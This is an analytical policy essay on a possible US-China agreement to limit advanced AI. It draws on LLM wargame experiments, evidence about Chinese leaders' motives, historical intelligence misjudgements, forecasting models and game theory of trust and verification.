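In each round, every player chooses whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The outcomes are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. A player does best by attacking while the other does nothing, next best if both do nothing, worse if both attack, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacks. The game lasts at most ten rounds, but in the basic version the models aren't told this.

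Chupilkin changed one feature at a time and ran each version 20 times with each model, which made 320 games.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with three players | 81.3% |
| The same, with two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who know there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |

Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Part of this increase arises because one attack is enough to start a war and three players have more chances to attack than two. GPT-5 Mini, for example, went to war in 15 of its 20 two-player games, as expected if each player attacked half the time. Adding a third such player would raise the rate from 75% to 87.5% without making any of them more aggressive. The actual rate was 95%, but with only 20 games the difference could be due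 to chance.

Sonnet's behaviour did change. It never attacked in the basic version, but 30% of its three-player games ended in war.

The third player in this game can also attack, and peace lasts only while every player refrains from attacking. This player is therefore more like a company that could restart the AI race alone than a senator who can veto a treaty.

Exchanging messages reduced the number of wars, even though promises were not binding. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise. Knowing that the game would end after round ten led to more wars. In the tenth round there is no future cooperation to protect, so each player does better by attacking. If both expect war in round ten, they have no reason to hold back in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Several models wrote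 out this reasoning before they attacked.

A US-China pause with a fixed end date might have a similar weakness, though governments can renegotiate the date and still have to deal with each other after the pause ends.

These results describe the models more than any government. In the basic version, GPT-5 went to war in 19 of 20 games and Sonnet in none, so the choice of model made far more difference than the third player did. A researcher who had tested only Sonnet would have found that two rivals do not go to war. Of the 52 wars in the basic version, 51 started in the first round, so the players hardly ever had a history of cooperation to build on.

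Chupilkin warns that the models are not state leaders and that their choices reflect their training and instructions. He recommends using them to test theories and generate hypotheses. He also cautions that the reasons a model writes before it moves are generated text and may not explain its choice. The game leaves out domestic politics, which he lists among the additions for later studies.

His review of earlier research gives some grounds for using models as stand-ins, since their answers to survey questions can approximate a population's average attitudes under certain conditions. That might help in modelling voters, but a treaty's success may depend on one president and one pivotal senator, whose attitudes may not be average. Researchers have often found models prone to escalation in wargames, with large differences between models. One study he cites, by Lamparth and colleagues in 2024,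 reports that language models and human experts behaved differently in wargames.

Telling a model to act as a particular leader wouldn't solve this problem. A model playing Donald Trump would have to rely largely on what people have written about him, and writers disagree about his motives. Anyone briefing a model or a person to play Xi Jinping would have even less evidence to draw on.

### What would make an exercise better evidence?

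The choice of players can decide the result. In the two RAND scenarios, the advice depended on participants' own judgments, so different participants could have given different advice. In the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of the 50 places went to current or former officials and 33 to analysts, but the mix varied a lot between runs. All 11 participants in the fourth run were current or former officials, while 11 of the 12 in the third were analysts, nine of them junior. The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between runs, so a difference between two groups' results might come from the people or from the changes.

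An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks adds that players' moods vary from day to day, that referees bring their own biases, and that games push people to act when real officials might wait. This pressure to act could make a treaty look either too easy or too hard to reach, because players may sign a deal or start a war just to make something happen. Real governments can leave a question unresolved, as Washington and Beijing have done with limits on AI development since 2024.

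Instructions can also determine the result. If the player acting as president is told to put stopping a catastrophe before everything else, we learn little when that player proposes a pause. The other players' responses are more informative because the organisers didn't dictate them. In the game that resembled Plan A, we therefore learn more from China's acceptance than from America's offer.

A better test would keep the scenario fixed and change only one motive. In some groups the president would want a legacy, and in others economic growth. The organisers would assign people to roles at random, and the referee wouldn't know which motive the president had been given. The organisers would also write down their predictions beforehand, for example that only the legacy-seeker would accept verified limits on both countries.

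Such a test needs many games. Suppose the legacy-seeker reaches a deal 80% of the time and the growth-seeker 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 39 games with each brief, or 78 in all. Girven reports more than 1,400 player hours for RAND's 52 runs, or about 27 hours each. At that rate, the 78 games needed to compare two motives for one player would take about 2,100 player hours. According to the article in War on the Rocks, even a well-funded organiser couldn't run enough games to account for every variable.

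Language models could play thousands of such games cheaply. Researchers might use those games to find which briefs seem to change the outcome, then test only those briefs with people. This would save time, but it could miss a motive that affects human players but not the models.

One game can be enough to reveal a move that nobody had planned for, as the Japanese navy's rehearsal did before Midway. If a player in the role of a company head finds a legal way to delay inspections for a year, the treaty's drafters can close that loophole without knowing how likely a real executive is to use it.

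## What can outsiders learn about Chinese leaders' motives?

American politicians and company leaders leave a large public record. Senators vote by name, companies have to warn investors about risks, and officials who lose an internal argument often tell reporters about it. In China, the most important discussions about AI take place among Xi Jinping and the other members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. The Party publishes short accounts of some of their meetings but no transcripts, and outsiders can rarely tell who disagreed with whom.

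Even a large record of a leader's public statements can be misleading. Trump has said that fears about AI are a hoax and that he doesn't mind guardrails, but these remarks may reveal more about his audiences than about him. Researchers can at least compare an American politician's words with votes, spending and leaks, while for Xi they often have only other official texts.

Secret information doesn't remove the problem. Victor (2024), who served as a senior China analyst at the Defense Department, writes in *China's Thickening Information Fog* that China has been a "hard target" for American intelligence agencies since 1949.

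### Speeches and official newspapers

A Chinese leader's speech is partly an instruction. Officials and companies study it to find out what Xi wants from them, so it can change what they do even if it doesn't express his private view.

In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, after one in 2018. The most detailed public account is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, specialists drew very different conclusions from it. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China wanted to win through wider use of AI rather than by racing to AGI. Paul Triolo thought Xi was responding to the threat of falling behind, and summed up the message as "game on for AI supremacy". Johanna Costigan thought policymakers tacitly supported AGI, as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

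Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, noticed that Xi called AI's risks "unprecedented", which no Chinese leader had done before. Xi didn't say which risks he meant. Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out that the report mentioned neither large language models nor AGI. Xi may have had little interest in them, but a leader who wanted superintelligence would also have good reason to leave it out of a text that American officials would read before deciding on chip controls.

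Xi was more specific in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI could get out of control. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. She warns that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She doesn't think the speech shows that Xi shares Western safety researchers' fear of an AI system that pursues its own goals.

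Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests two reasons for the change. Chinese models are now close to the frontier, so their dangers seem less distant. China also wants to lead on AI internationally, which requires showing that it shares other countries' concerns. In the race-or-pause game, only the first reason would raise the value Xi puts on L, the loss from a catastrophe.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative an outlet. But the article doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take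 it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Its intended audience is also unclear, because a warning published just before a summit might be meant for Chinese officials or for Americans.

Ordinary newspapers are weaker evidence. In September, a state news site carried a Global Times report about Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). The editors may have thought the warning was important, or they may have enjoyed publishing an American company's doubts about its own product. Censorship makes silence even harder to interpret, because when a topic disappears from the press, editors may have lost interest or been ordered to drop it.

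### Laws, plans and companies

Plans and budgets commit the government to spending money, so they are better evidence than speeches. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the five-year plan China released in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one. This shows that AI has become a higher priority, but the count does not distinguish factory robots from a project to build superintelligence. *China's next five-year bet on AI* (Arcesati) finds themes of self-reliance and wide adoption in the plan, along with "a lot of hype". Officials who want money for an existing project have a reason to describe it as AI.

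Texts for a domestic audience may be franker than those for foreigners. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 Chinese and American policy and company documents, excluding international declarations. It found at least moderate agreement between the two countries on every major category of risk except privacy. But it used documents collected in April 2024, and Trump revoked an important one, Biden's executive order on AI, before the study came out. Chinese rules can change quickly too, and officials often enforce them in short campaigns, so the text of a law may not show how seriously leaders take it.

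Chinese company leaders sometimes speak more openly than officials. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". These statements are evidence of what the companies want, or at least of what they want investors and engineers to believe, but they are evidence of what Xi wants only if he directs the companies' research or gives them scarce resources for it.

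Executives may also not know what the government is planning. At the Shanghai conference, the heads of Chinese laboratories said officials had not pressured them to stop releasing open models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* contrasts this with press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. The executives may have kept quiet about what they knew, or officials may not have told them yet.

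### Who gets to talk to foreigners?

Chinese experts publish a lot about AI, and some advise the government. Around Trump's May 2026 visit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued for narrow cooperation where both countries clearly share a risk. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted to exchange methods for evaluating models, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States defined alone. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects these views. It warns that they are not official policy but says they help shape the debate.

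Expert proposals sometimes become law. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* gives the example of Zhang Xinbao, a professor who led a draft of China's personal information law in 2019 and worked on the legislation until it passed in 2021. The law resembles his draft in some ways.

Experts also disagree in public, within limits. Zhou Tianyong, a former deputy director of research at the Central Party School, argues in *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform* that AI may reduce household income faster than it creates new income. He would rather loosen restrictions on land, labour and business. So even people with a background in Party institutions question the reliance on technology. But outsiders see only what the censors allow, and an expert may save franker advice for a private report.

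Chinese officials' choice of who attends meetings abroad affects what foreigners hear in person. Suppose 30 of China's 100 leading AI experts support limits on development, and officials approve ten of the 100 for a meeting with Americans. If officials include eight supporters because those experts get on well with foreigners, the Americans will hear support for limits from 80% of the experts they meet, compared with 30% of the full group, even if everyone speaks honestly.

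The best-known meetings of this kind are Track 2 dialogues, talks between experts who don't formally represent their governments. Since October 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds on AI and security, paid for by private foundations. The two institutions have published a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions. Scientists in a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval.

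Chinese participants tend to work more closely with the state than their American counterparts do. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, this gives them more influence over policy, but foreigners can't easily tell whether they are giving their own analysis or an official message. Either would be useful, because an official message reveals a negotiating position and an adviser's own analysis reveals how that adviser thinks.

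Outsiders can look for a dialogue's influence by checking whether its ideas later appear in official texts. In the April 2025 forum, Scott Singer noted that Xi had called AI a "global public good", a phrase from the scientists' 2024 meeting in Venice. The dialogue may have influenced the wording, but Xi could use the phrase to ask for American technology as easily as to ask for safety research.

Official talks have a similar problem. Brookings' *Why should America negotiate with China?* describes many meetings under President Obama as recitals of old talking points. It also reports that Americans often cite broken promises, such as Xi's 2015 pledge not to militarise China's outposts in the South China Sea. In a 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services, but it didn't. Beijing may never have intended to, but the pandemic began just as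 the deal was signed, so the defection could have been involuntary. Americans who treat every broken promise as a lie will underestimate what China is willing to do.

### What analysts bring to the evidence

Intelligence agencies sometimes intercept conversations that no public source would reveal. But they can misunderstand what they hear, and leaders may lie to their own subordinates. Defectors can describe institutions from the inside, though each knows only part of the system, and their information goes out of date. They also depend on their hosts, which gives them a reason to say what the hosts want to hear.

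Analysts have incentives too. One who misses a secret Chinese superintelligence project will probably suffer more than one who warns about a project that doesn't exist. An American company that opposes regulation benefits if people believe China is racing, and a campaigner for a treaty benefits if people believe Chinese leaders are worried about AI. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks that Americans who are anxious about losing to China overreact to evidence that confirms their fears and often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

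Mirror-imaging is the mistake of assuming that other people think as we do. Someone in Washington who believes that superintelligence will determine how this century goes may find it hard to imagine that Xi doesn't. A safety researcher can make the same mistake by assuming that Xi means what they do by "loss of control". It is just as risky to assume the opposite, that Chinese leaders care only about power and can't fear an accident.

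### Superintelligence, economic growth or control?

These problems all affect the dispute over what Chinese leaders want from AI, which matters for any agreement. Some specialists think the leaders are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. Others think they mainly want AI used throughout the economy, or that they care most about keeping the Party in control and China independent of foreign technology.

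The most detailed case for the first view is Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. The central government's 2017 AI plan included research on general AI. In 2020, Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI, and the city's 2023 measures called for exploring new paths to AGI. Shanghai followed with its own programme in April 2025, the month Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* adds that some Chinese researchers hope to reach AGI through machines that learn by acting in the physical world.

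These programmes are real, but outsiders partly infer the national leaders' ambition. The Jamestown article treats Xi's 2018 remarks as a blueprint that assumed AGI, although he didn't use the term, and his 2025 remarks as a tacit endorsement. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that does many ordinary tasks. City officials who fund AGI may want better software for their hospitals, or may use the label because it attracts investment.

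The evidence that leaders want economic growth from AI is more direct. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI+" plan to spread AI through industry, science, consumer services and government. VandeHei says the goal is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of a two-country AGI race powerful but misleading. AEI, an American think tank, reports that most delegates at one of China's annual parliamentary meetings saw AGI as a distant goal.

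Some of this evidence comes from people with a reason to play down the race. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports that a panel there also described AI+ as a productivity programme, but a Davos audience includes foreign investors and politicians whom China would like to reassure. Loke's evidence is stronger because it concerns resources. She says that after ChatGPT appeared, the government tried to make data and computing power available nationwide rather than put its key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

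Leaders who want growth may not want limits on AI. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development came first and that fear of losing control was no reason to slow it. He did accept restrictions on systems that might change their own goals, according to the South China Morning Post, as relayed by TASS.

The evidence for control as a motive comes largely from the security services. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power. In an April essay for *Qiushi*, he had listed the technology contest between great powers among six kinds of threat to China, according to Trivium China (2026). On 26 November, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think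 tank with ties to Chinese intelligence, called for stronger central Party leadership over security and less dependence on foreign technology in a front-page article in the Central Party School's newspaper, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026).

Chen and Fu may be right about the threat, but their institutions would also gain from a bigger effort to counter it. A minister of industry might give equally sincere reasons to worry more about growth. There is other evidence that control is important, however. Xi told the Politburo in 2025 to build independent and controllable AI hardware and software, and Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, considers China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

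Xi could have all three aims. The Jamestown article argues that frontier research and wide use support each other, and better domestic models would also reduce dependence on the United States. For a treaty, the important question is which aim he would give up first. These rough predictions assume one aim outweighs the others.

| Main aim | A verified cap on the most advanced AI | Foreign inspectors in data centres | Buying more American chips |
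|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Refuse, unless China expects to lose the race | Refuse | Accept |
| Economic growth | Accept if existing models can still spread | Accept if business secrets are safe | Accept |
| Control and self-reliance | Accept if the cap also protects the Party | Strongly resist | Accept only while China needs them |

Chinese leaders openly describe growth and control as goals, so the public record supports those motives more directly than it supports a superintelligence motive. That doesn't rule out superintelligence, which a government might prefer to pursue quietly. The evidence is also changing. The warning in *Qiushi* appeared less than two months after VandeHei wrote, in September, that China doesn't get worked up about rogue AI.

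China has fewer advanced chips than it wants, so how they are allocated would be better evidence of its leaders' motives than speeches are. If the government diverted chips from factories and hospitals to train one enormous model, it would be giving up growth for something it valued more. Outsiders would have to establish that the government ordered the change, since a company might do the same for its own reasons.

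### China is not a single player either

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes several Chinese institutions with overlapping responsibility for AI. The Cyberspace Administration controls online content and approves AI services. The industry ministry wants to modernise manufacturing, the planning commission directs investment, and the military and security services have their own interests. No institution both specialises in testing the most advanced models and has authority over the others.

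It is risky to infer China's position from its negotiators. The foreign ministry can discuss principles, but it lacks the rank to direct the planning commission or the armed forces. The commerce ministry controls some export rules, but more powerful bodies can overrule it. Vice-premier He Lifeng, who leads the talks with Bessent, oversees finance and trade and has influence in the planning commission, but the military has a separate chain of command. In a two-level game, he might agree in good faith to something that other parts of the Chinese state would refuse to carry out.

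Some important officials may never meet the Americans. Cai Qi is Xi's chief of staff and holds posts in the commissions that oversee national security and the internet, so warnings about AI from those bodies are likely to reach Xi quickly. Ding Xuexiang, another vice-premier, is responsible for science and technology policy. Xi's view of AI may depend on which of them briefs him and what their staffs have told them. Asia Society suggests watching whether China's delegation includes Zeng Yi, a respected AI safety scientist. His presence would show that Beijing wanted technical expertise at the talks, though not that it would take his advice.

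Local governments have their own aims. Their officials benefit from investment, growth and famous companies, so they may protect a local AI developer from rules made in Beijing. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitoring equipment. They stopped only after the central government sent its own inspectors.

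*A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI systems, with national regulators who have adequate independence from politicians and can shut down training or revoke a company's licence. Chinese regulators answer to the Party and can also come under pressure from local governments and companies, so they could hardly be this independent even if Xi wanted the moratorium to work. A treaty could more realistically rely on international inspection of competent state regulators, because China already accepts such inspection at civil nuclear sites.

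Companies could also evade the limits, for instance by training several smaller models and combining them later. Suppose foreign inspectors found a hidden training run at a company in Anhui province. Xi might have ordered it, or provincial officials might have hidden it from him. Washington would want to retaliate in the first case and to help Beijing enforce its own rules in the second, but inspectors couldn't tell the two cases apart by examining the computers.

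Even an accurate account of everyone's aims could become outdated. While China depends on foreign chips, its leaders have a reason to keep an agreement that gives them access to those chips. If Chinese factories could make equally good chips, the same leaders might decide to leave the agreement.

### How governments have misread their rivals

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies completed an estimate of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. The analysts recognised that nuclear missiles there would give Moscow a considerable military advantage. They still thought the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was unlikely to send them, because he had never taken such a risk outside Soviet territory. The first missiles had already arrived, and an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October.

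Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the estimate, defended it in an article two years later. He argued that his analysts had correctly judged how dangerous the move would be for the Soviet Union, and that Khrushchev had miscalculated. This may be true, but it doesn't help someone who has to predict what a leader will do. The analysts had inferred Khrushchev's choice from their own view of the risk. An American who thinks racing to superintelligence would be reckless could make the same mistake by concluding that Xi won't try it.

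Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told American officials that there were no such missiles in Cuba. He later wrote that Moscow had not told him about them. A Chinese diplomat or Track 2 participant who denies that China has a superintelligence project could likewise be sincere but mistaken.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons. It then greatly expanded its secret programme, partly through a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and persuaded some American scientists that this was plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led the investigation that traced the deaths to the laboratory.

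Defectors were essential in this case. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western governments had thought. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly breaking the convention too, and that he changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991. The programme therefore showed that Moscow was cheating, but not that everyone involved wanted an advantage, since some thought they were catching up.

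American agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. Their evidence included his long record of obstructing inspectors, which seemed to make sense only if he was hiding something. After the 2003 invasion, a team led by Charles Duelfer searched the country, read captured documents and questioned Saddam and his aides. Duelfer reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

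According to Duelfer, Saddam wanted sanctions lifted and intended to restore some of his weapons programmes afterwards. But he also wanted Iran to think he might still be dangerous, which gave him a reason to stay ambiguous that had little to do with the United States. Steve Coll's *The Achilles Trap* adds that Saddam assumed the CIA already knew he had no such weapons, though each side had misjudged what the other knew.

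Even then, Duelfer had to infer part of the motive. He found no written plan to restore the weapons, and relied on what Saddam's aides had understood from his occasional remarks. These aides were prisoners with a reason to please their questioners or protect themselves. If this much uncertainty remained after an invasion, outsiders are unlikely to determine Xi's motives by reading his speeches. A refusal to admit inspectors to Chinese data centres might conceal a forbidden project or how far behind China was.

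### What archives reveal later

In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), the historian Joseph Torigian compares outside accounts of the power struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao with evidence from archives, memoirs and interviews. Many accounts attribute the winners' success to their policies. The usual account of the Chinese struggle is that Deng Xiaoping defeated Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, because Deng wanted economic reform and Hua wanted to continue Mao's policies.

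Torigian finds that Hua and Deng disagreed much less than in the official story. Hua already supported opening the economy to foreign technology and investment, and the Party later exaggerated his loyalty to Mao's ideas. Deng had more prestige as a veteran of the revolution and better connections in the army. Outsiders who relied on the official story thought Deng won for the reasons used to justify his victory.

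Family background has also misled outsiders. Xi's father, Xi Zhongxun, had a reputation as a reformer and was persecuted for years under Mao, so some foreign observers expected his son to be a liberal leader when he took power in 2012. Torigian's 2025 biography of the father, *The Party's Interests Come First*, describes a man who remained devoted to the Party despite what it had done to him.

Archives have gaps too, and Chinese ones have become harder to use under Xi. Torigian also studies earlier leaders, so his findings can't show how today's Politburo makes decisions about AI. But they are a reason to avoid dividing Chinese officials into supporters of safety and supporters of racing, then predicting policy from which group seems to be rising. If personal loyalty decides who gets promoted, an official who has warned about superintelligence could gain power without any change in what Xi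 wants from AI.

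## How can a model be used when motives are uncertain?

American negotiators have to decide what to offer Xi Jinping before the archives open and historians can study his motives. A modeller who doesn't know what Xi wants can still combine experts' estimates, assign a probability to each possible set of motives, or look for a deal that would work under most of them.

### Combining experts' estimates

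The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, one of the creators of selectorate theory, has been forecasting political decisions since the 1980s. For his forecasts, experts on a decision estimate three numbers for each person or group who could affect it: their position, the most influence they could exert, and how much attention they give the issue.

The simplest forecast is an average of the actors' positions. Each actor's weight is their influence multiplied by their attention, as Bueno de Mesquita (2011) explains in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*. This invented example measures positions on the earlier 0–100 scale for the strictness of an AI agreement.

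| Chinese actor | Influence | Attention | Weight | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 50% | 50 | 60 or 20 |
| Security ministries | 50 | 80% | 40 | 20 |
| Technology ministries | 40 | 50% | 20 | 50 |

The weights add up to 110. If the leader's position is 60, the forecast is (50 × 60 + 40 × 20 + 20 × 50) / 110 = 43.6. If his position is 20, the forecast is 25.5. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the leader's position, which is the number outsiders know least about. A ten-point mistake about the technology ministries' position would move the forecast by less than two points, so more research on them would help very little.

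Asking more experts doesn't necessarily resolve uncertainty about motives. If half of them say 60 and half say 20, a modeller who uses the average of 40 gets a forecast of about 35, which is wrong whichever group is right. The experts may also have read the same speeches and made the same mistake.

The formula also assumes that the leader compromises with his ministries. If he can overrule them, the answer is 60 or 20, and the ministries matter only if they change his mind.

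### How accurate are the forecasts?

Bueno de Mesquita's full model adds bargaining. Each actor decides whether to challenge each of the others to change position, considering who would support whom. Some actors then shift position, and the process repeats.

The best-known evidence for this model comes from the CIA. According to evaluations by Stanley Feder, a former analyst there, it was accurate about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases. The Hoover Institution quotes Feder as saying that the forecasts he tested were made before the events.

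It is hard to know how impressive the 90% figure is. Bueno de Mesquita says its meaning is less clear than he would like, because most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. If nine in ten proposed treaties failed, someone who always predicted failure would also be right 90% of the time. The critic Kesten Green pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the model's data were right about 90% of the time too. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Feder also counted exact hits, which the model achieved about 60% of the time and the analysts half as often.

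Other researchers have had trouble checking the model because its code is unpublished. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, reconstructed it from his papers. Their version reproduced most of a 1994 example about when European governments would apply emission standards to medium-sized cars, but gave very different results from his for a 1997 example. In the 1994 case, the results changed a lot when they altered an arbitrary number, the probability that an unchallenged actor keeps its position. The forecast also kept changing from round to round, so it depended on when they stopped. They concluded that it would be premature to build on the model.

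The car example shows what modelling the bargaining can add. The governments wanted delays of 4 to 10 years, and the weighted average of their positions was about 7.4. Bueno de Mesquita's model predicted 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks went on a little longer. The actual delay was 8.83 years. But this is one case, and he chose it to illustrate his method.

A larger comparison, in *The European Union Decides* (Thomson, Stokman, Achen and colleagues, 2006), was less favourable. The book tested several models on 162 issues that the EU had settled, and Achen found that the weighted average did at least as well as the more complicated models. Bueno de Mesquita later used the same issues to test a new model. The weighted average had a mean error of 22.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 22.8 for his new model and 30.2 for his old one.

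He designed his models for disputes in which the parties can threaten each other, and he argues that the EU is a hard test because its members bargain constantly and can trade favours. The US-China talks are closer to the kind of dispute he designed the models for. His new model also needs a fourth number, which measures how far each actor would rather reach an agreement than hold firm. On nine EU issues for which he had this number, the new model's average error was 8.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the weighted average. But when he gave every actor the same middling value, the error rose to 22.2.

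The new model's advantage over a simple average disappeared when one of its inputs was missing. This is a serious problem for using the model on China, because outsiders would have to guess that input for nearly every Chinese leader. The simple average also had a typical error of 22.5 points in the EU, which is larger than the gap between the two forecasts in the Chinese example.

### How much trust does a deal need?

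A weighted average gives each leader one position, which hides that Xi might have either of two very different sets of preferences. Game theorists handle this by giving a player several possible types, each with its own preferences. The other players don't know which type they face, but they can estimate the probability of each.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, uses types to explain when mistrustful states can still cooperate. He defines trust as the probability that the other side prefers returning cooperation to exploiting it. For example, suppose the United States wants both countries to hold back on AI and values the outcomes as follows.

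| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The US races | 2 | 1 |

If China holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least 0.5.

Verification lowers this threshold by making being cheated less harmful. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of discovering a breach early enough for the United States to rejoin the race on equal terms, an outcome worth 1. Being cheated is then worth 0.8 on average instead of 0. Holding back is worth 3*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), which is at least 1 + *p* when *p* is about 0.17 or more. So Washington can accept the deal even if it thinks China will probably cheat.

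American decision-makers may need different amounts of verification even if they value the outcomes the same way. With these payoffs, a president who sees a 30% chance that China will hold back needs inspectors to have at least a 57% chance of catching a breach in time. A pivotal senator who puts China's chance of holding back at 10% needs at least 89%. A treaty needs the stricter inspections because it needs the senator's vote, while the weaker ones would be enough for an executive agreement.

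China could also race despite wanting mutual restraint, because it doesn't trust the United States. If there is a 70% chance that Xi wants mutual restraint, and a 60% chance that he would then trust Washington enough to hold back, the chance that China holds back is 42%. That is too low without verification but easily high enough with it. Inspections of American data centres would also help by giving Xi more reason to trust Washington.

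### Why cheap statements don't reveal a type

Washington could also try to learn which type it faces. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that Xi is trustworthy, with the same preferences as the United States in the table. Otherwise he is an opportunist, who gets 3 from racing while the United States holds back and 2 from mutual restraint. If he announces that he wants restraint, the estimate should stay at 30%, because both types would say this. Each gets 3 if the United States believes him and 1 if both countries race.

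A costly signal is an act that reveals a player's motives because a player with other motives would lose too much by doing it. The opportunist must lose more from the act than the trustworthy leader does. In this example, both types gain 2 from being believed, so both would make an impressive gesture even if they lost 1.5 by making it, and the gesture wouldn't show which type a leader was. Letting foreign inspectors into a computing centre might lose a leader with nothing to hide 0.5 in confidentiality, but lose a leader with a secret project there 2.5, so only the leader with nothing to hide would let them in.

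An imperfect signal can still be useful. If 80% of trustworthy leaders and 20% of opportunists would admit the inspectors, seeing Xi admit them should raise the estimated probability that he is trustworthy from 30% to about 63%. If he refused, it should fall to about 10%.

Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. One way to provide this reassurance is to begin with a smaller agreement. An example with the same payoffs shows that the size of this agreement matters.

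Suppose each country thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. It expects a trustworthy government to hold back in the first agreement and an opportunist to race. In the main agreement, a trustworthy government will hold back only if both countries held back in the first. The table shows a government's average total payoff from the two agreements for each choice it can make in the first. A size of 0.2 means the payoffs in the first agreement are a fifth of those in the main one.

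| Size of the first agreement | Trustworthy, holds back | Trustworthy, races | Opportunist, holds back | Opportunist, races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.87 | 1.27 | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 6.00 |

If the first agreement is very small, an opportunist does better by complying with it and cheating on the main one, so compliance is little evidence of trustworthiness. If the first agreement is very large, even a trustworthy government is too afraid of being cheated to comply. The two types behave differently only when the first agreement's size is between two-thirds and 2.

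Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this theory on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. They paired the players at random, varied the cash rewards to make each one trustworthy or opportunistic, and told them the probability that their partner was trustworthy. The rewards had the same proportions as the payoffs in the example. Each pair played a first round with lower, equal or higher stakes than the second.

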